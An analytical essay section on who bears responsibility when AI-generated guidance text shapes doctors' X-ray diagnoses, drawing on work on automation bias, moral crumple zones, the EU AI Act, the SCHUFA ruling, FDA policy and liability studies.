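A doctor still signs the report, whichever of these remedies a hospital adopts. Banerjee and colleagues think this settles who is responsible. In their 2023 paper, they state that under learning to guide "responsibilities cannot be shifted", because the person takes every decision. In the March 2026 version of their longer paper, they describe the decision maker as always "responsible for the final decision".

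The argument identifies who issues the decision, but not who shapes it or who is responsible if it is wrong. Suppose the guidance leaves out a small pneumothorax, and a doctor with forty scans still to read signs a normal report. The doctor issued that decision, but the model helped shape it by drawing attention elsewhere, as did the manager by setting the workload. If the patient is harmed, a court or regulator will decide who is responsible, and the developers can't settle that in advance by leaving the last step to the doctor.

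### Who shapes the decision

SLOG's training tries to shape decisions. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned their captioners to write text that, once an expert interprets it, "leads to the same diagnosis entailed by the impression". Each training scan therefore has a target diagnosis, and the method succeeds when the expert reaches it. This isn't a fault if the target is right, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine has no part in the decision.

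Their test with a pulmonologist shows how much the text can affect a doctor's decisions. For the same 55 cases, the doctor marked conditions as present 127 times with one captioner's text and 177 times with the other's, not counting the label for a normal scan. The doctor may have had only the text to go on, which would exaggerate its influence, but the doctor still made every decision in both rounds.

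Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, propose a way to put a number on the human share. They start with the uncertainty about what the decision will be, measured in bits, and ask how much of it remains once the machine's output is known:

human share = remaining uncertainty / original uncertainty

The share is zero if a doctor always copies the text and 100% if the text doesn't help predict the decision.

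In the earlier effusion example, the guidance mentioned an effusion for 260 of 1,000 patients, and doctors who looked again at the scan accepted 191 of those statements. If they never diagnose an effusion that the text doesn't mention, the uncertainty about their decision is 0.70 bits before anyone sees the text and 0.22 bits afterwards, so the doctors' share is about 31%. The text largely determines the outcome, even though the doctors issue all 1,000 decisions and catch three quarters of the false statements.

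When applied to a single set of records, the measure also gives a low share to a doctor who studies every scan and agrees with an accurate text, even if the text didn't change any decisions. To tell the two doctors apart, researchers would have to vary the text for the same scan and see whether the decision changes with it.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. He argues that they share two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign to them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a human is officially in charge, and frontline staff take the blame that belongs to the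 agencies and vendors who chose the system.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that current US proposals for AI in government still assume accountability will survive as long as a person reviews the output.

Some of Green's evidence is about people reviewing a machine's answer, which guidance doesn't provide. Green calls support without specific recommendations a promising direction. But the paper also reports that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm highlights. For example, a judge who sees a risk score may care more about risk and less about the other purposes of sentencing. The purpose of guidance is to highlight information, so this objection applies to it at least as strongly as to a recommendation.

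Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review this justification and reject it. For guidance, this would mean a trial in which doctors receive texts with known errors. A hospital that could not show that doctors catch enough of the errors could not cite the doctor as its safeguard.

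### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the system and the people behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained from the core's cooling system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the backup pumps.

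The operators' action made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish argues that the operators had far less control than they appeared to have. They acted on wrong information, in a control room that others had designed, at a plant whose managers had ignored trouble with the same pipes for weeks.

The same pattern appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

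### Control or the appearance of it

The best argument that guidance gives doctors real control is that, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, they can check what the machine tells them. They can compare the text with the scan, and because they reach the conclusion themselves, they can also consider anything the model never saw. Some experiments support this argument. In the German test of reporting illegal posts, people resisted the machine's errors far better when it gave arguments for and against than when it gave a single recommendation.

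Control also depends on practice. Elish's other main example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude suddenly had to do so. A doctor who diagnoses every scan should be better prepared to work without the machine than one who has spent years approving its answers, though no long-term study has tested this for guidance.

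One argument against guidance is that people can't easily notice influence that doesn't look like advice. A doctor who overrules a prediction such as "pneumonia, 81" knows that they disagree with the machine, but one who reads a selective description may never realize there was anything to disagree with. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, people low in need for cognition followed the AI's errors more often when they saw only its explanation.

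Guidance may also make it harder to find out afterwards what went wrong. When software shows a recommendation, the hospital can record what it recommended, what the doctor decided and how often the two agree. When the software writes guidance instead, the records may contain only the doctor's wrong diagnosis and a text in which every sentence is true. An investigator would have to work out what the text left out. The doctor could therefore take more of the blame for the software's failures than if it had shown a recommendation.

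Both arguments can hold in the same hospital. A doctor with time to look at the scan has real control over how they judge a visible finding that the text names, but very little over an omission they have no reason to suspect. A hospital can give doctors more control by having them read the scan before the text, and it can at least make the text's influence traceable by keeping the exact text with each report. A hospital that gives a doctor twelve seconds per scan cannot reasonably hold them solely responsible for what the text omitted.

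### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer still has duties when it leaves the decision to a person. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Hospitals and other users have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

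The provision on automation bias specifically mentions systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. The word "information" means that this group includes systems that give guidance as well as those that give predictions.

A doctor can easily disregard a text such as "There is a patchy opacity at the base of the left lung, and there is a pleural effusion," since the software has not made a decision. Interpreting the text correctly is harder. The doctor needs to know whether it leaves out the top of the lung because the model found nothing there or because the model can't assess that area. To understand the model's limits, the doctor would also need to know which conditions its texts tend to miss. With the SLOG captioners, a simulated reader missed almost all cases of pneumonia, and nothing in the wording of an individual text would reveal that.

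Article 14 lists abilities but sets no minimum level of performance, such as the share of false statements that doctors must catch in a test. A developer could supply training slides and a button for hiding the text, but Green's objection would still apply if doctors kept missing errors in the text.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions on credit or public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks. Software that reads X-rays for diagnosis normally falls in the second group, so the later date applies. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

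For the listed uses, developers of guidance might try to claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. It covers systems that perform only a preparatory task and do not materially influence the outcome, unless they profile people. Guidance can be described as preparatory, but a developer who shows that it improves decisions has also shown that it influences them.

### When a score is already the decision

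An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for instance when the person explicitly consents. A company could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee make the final decision.

The EU Court of Justice limited that route in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold lenders scores that estimated how likely people were to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and the agency would not give the details. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

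The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise leave people unprotected, because the agency would owe them nothing if it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

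This test gives a different result for each decision based on the X-ray text. If the hospital's doctors filled in the label for pleural effusion by copying the sentence almost every time, a patient could argue that the software had decided whether an effusion was present. Although the text and the signature would be the same, the text would be much less likely to count as the decision on whether to treat for pneumonia, which also depends on other information about the patient.

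A court might not extend the ruling this far. The ruling concerned a number that one company sold to another, the judges did not define how heavily a decision maker must rely on the output, and a single label on a report may not affect a patient significantly enough. If the ruling did apply, the hospital would face stricter conditions than a lender, because Article 22 further limits automated decisions based on health data. The court's reasoning is still directly relevant to the 2023 paper's claim, because the court considered how people used the output as well as who issued the decision.

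### The FDA and independent review

The first question in US law is whether decision-support software is a medical device. Under a 2016 law, it isn't one if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional or offer them recommendations. And the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

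Guidance seems well suited to the last criterion, since a doctor can compare a sentence with a scan. But the X-ray text fails the first criterion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current policy, treats software that takes a medical image as input as a device, however easily a doctor can check the result. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) reads the update as confirming the earlier position. Device status leaves the software under FDA oversight, which can include review before it goes on sale, but doesn't ban it.

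In one of the FDA's examples, a radiologist writes that there is an opacity and an effusion, and software turns these findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. If only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. If the software also reads the scan to produce the findings, the rules apply. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in a presentation about the policy, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the image analysis makes the difference.

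The FDA would regulate a program that only describes an X-ray more strictly than one that names a diagnosis from a radiologist's description. Learning to guide treats the named diagnosis as the greater threat to human control. The FDA's ranking makes sense if the main danger is a false or missing finding, because a radiologist who writes the description has already looked at the scan, while one who gets it from a program may not have looked carefully.

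The independent-review criterion can't exempt the X-ray text, but it is still a useful test of the text. To review the text independently, a professional would need more than the scan. The FDA recommends telling the professional, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the software, which patients the data came from, and what is missing or unknown in the current case. Our two-finding text contains none of this, so the developer would have to supply it with the text.

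The FDA does not consider its criterion for independent review met when a decision is critical and time-sensitive, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The same doctor could therefore review the same sentence independently in a clinic but not in an emergency room with a patient who can hardly breathe. The agency's definition of automation bias also includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, which can happen when guidance leaves something out.

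### Who people blame

Who pays when a guided diagnosis harms a patient depends on liability law, not on any of these three tests. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient who can show that defective software caused an injury will be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. Claims against doctors usually depend on whether they took reasonable care, which a jury often decides in the US.

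In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors might judge a doctor who receives advice from an AI system. They gave 2,000 US adults a story in which the AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor.

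In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave participants stories in which a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the machine even against their own judgement. Guidance might reduce that pressure because it contains no recommendation to reject, but the text can still be used as evidence against the doctor who read it. If it mentions "a possible small nodule" and the radiologist does not report one, a jury may see little difference between that and ignoring an alarm. The radiologist is better placed if the text omits the nodule, since they can at least point out that the software missed it too.

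Green notes that automation can reduce people's sense of responsibility for a decision. Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from systems of differing quality. Participants' ratings of their own responsibility largely tracked how much they actually contributed, except among people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on the system too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

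These experiments varied what the AI advised, whether it was right, or how good it was, but none compared a recommendation with guidance. A direct test would give some doctors a wrong finding as a recommendation and others the same finding as guidance. It would then ask the doctors how responsible they feel for the error, and ask mock jurors how responsible the doctors are. If the doctors who read guidance made the same mistakes but felt more responsible and jurors blamed them more, leaving out the recommendation would have shifted responsibility onto them without giving them more control.
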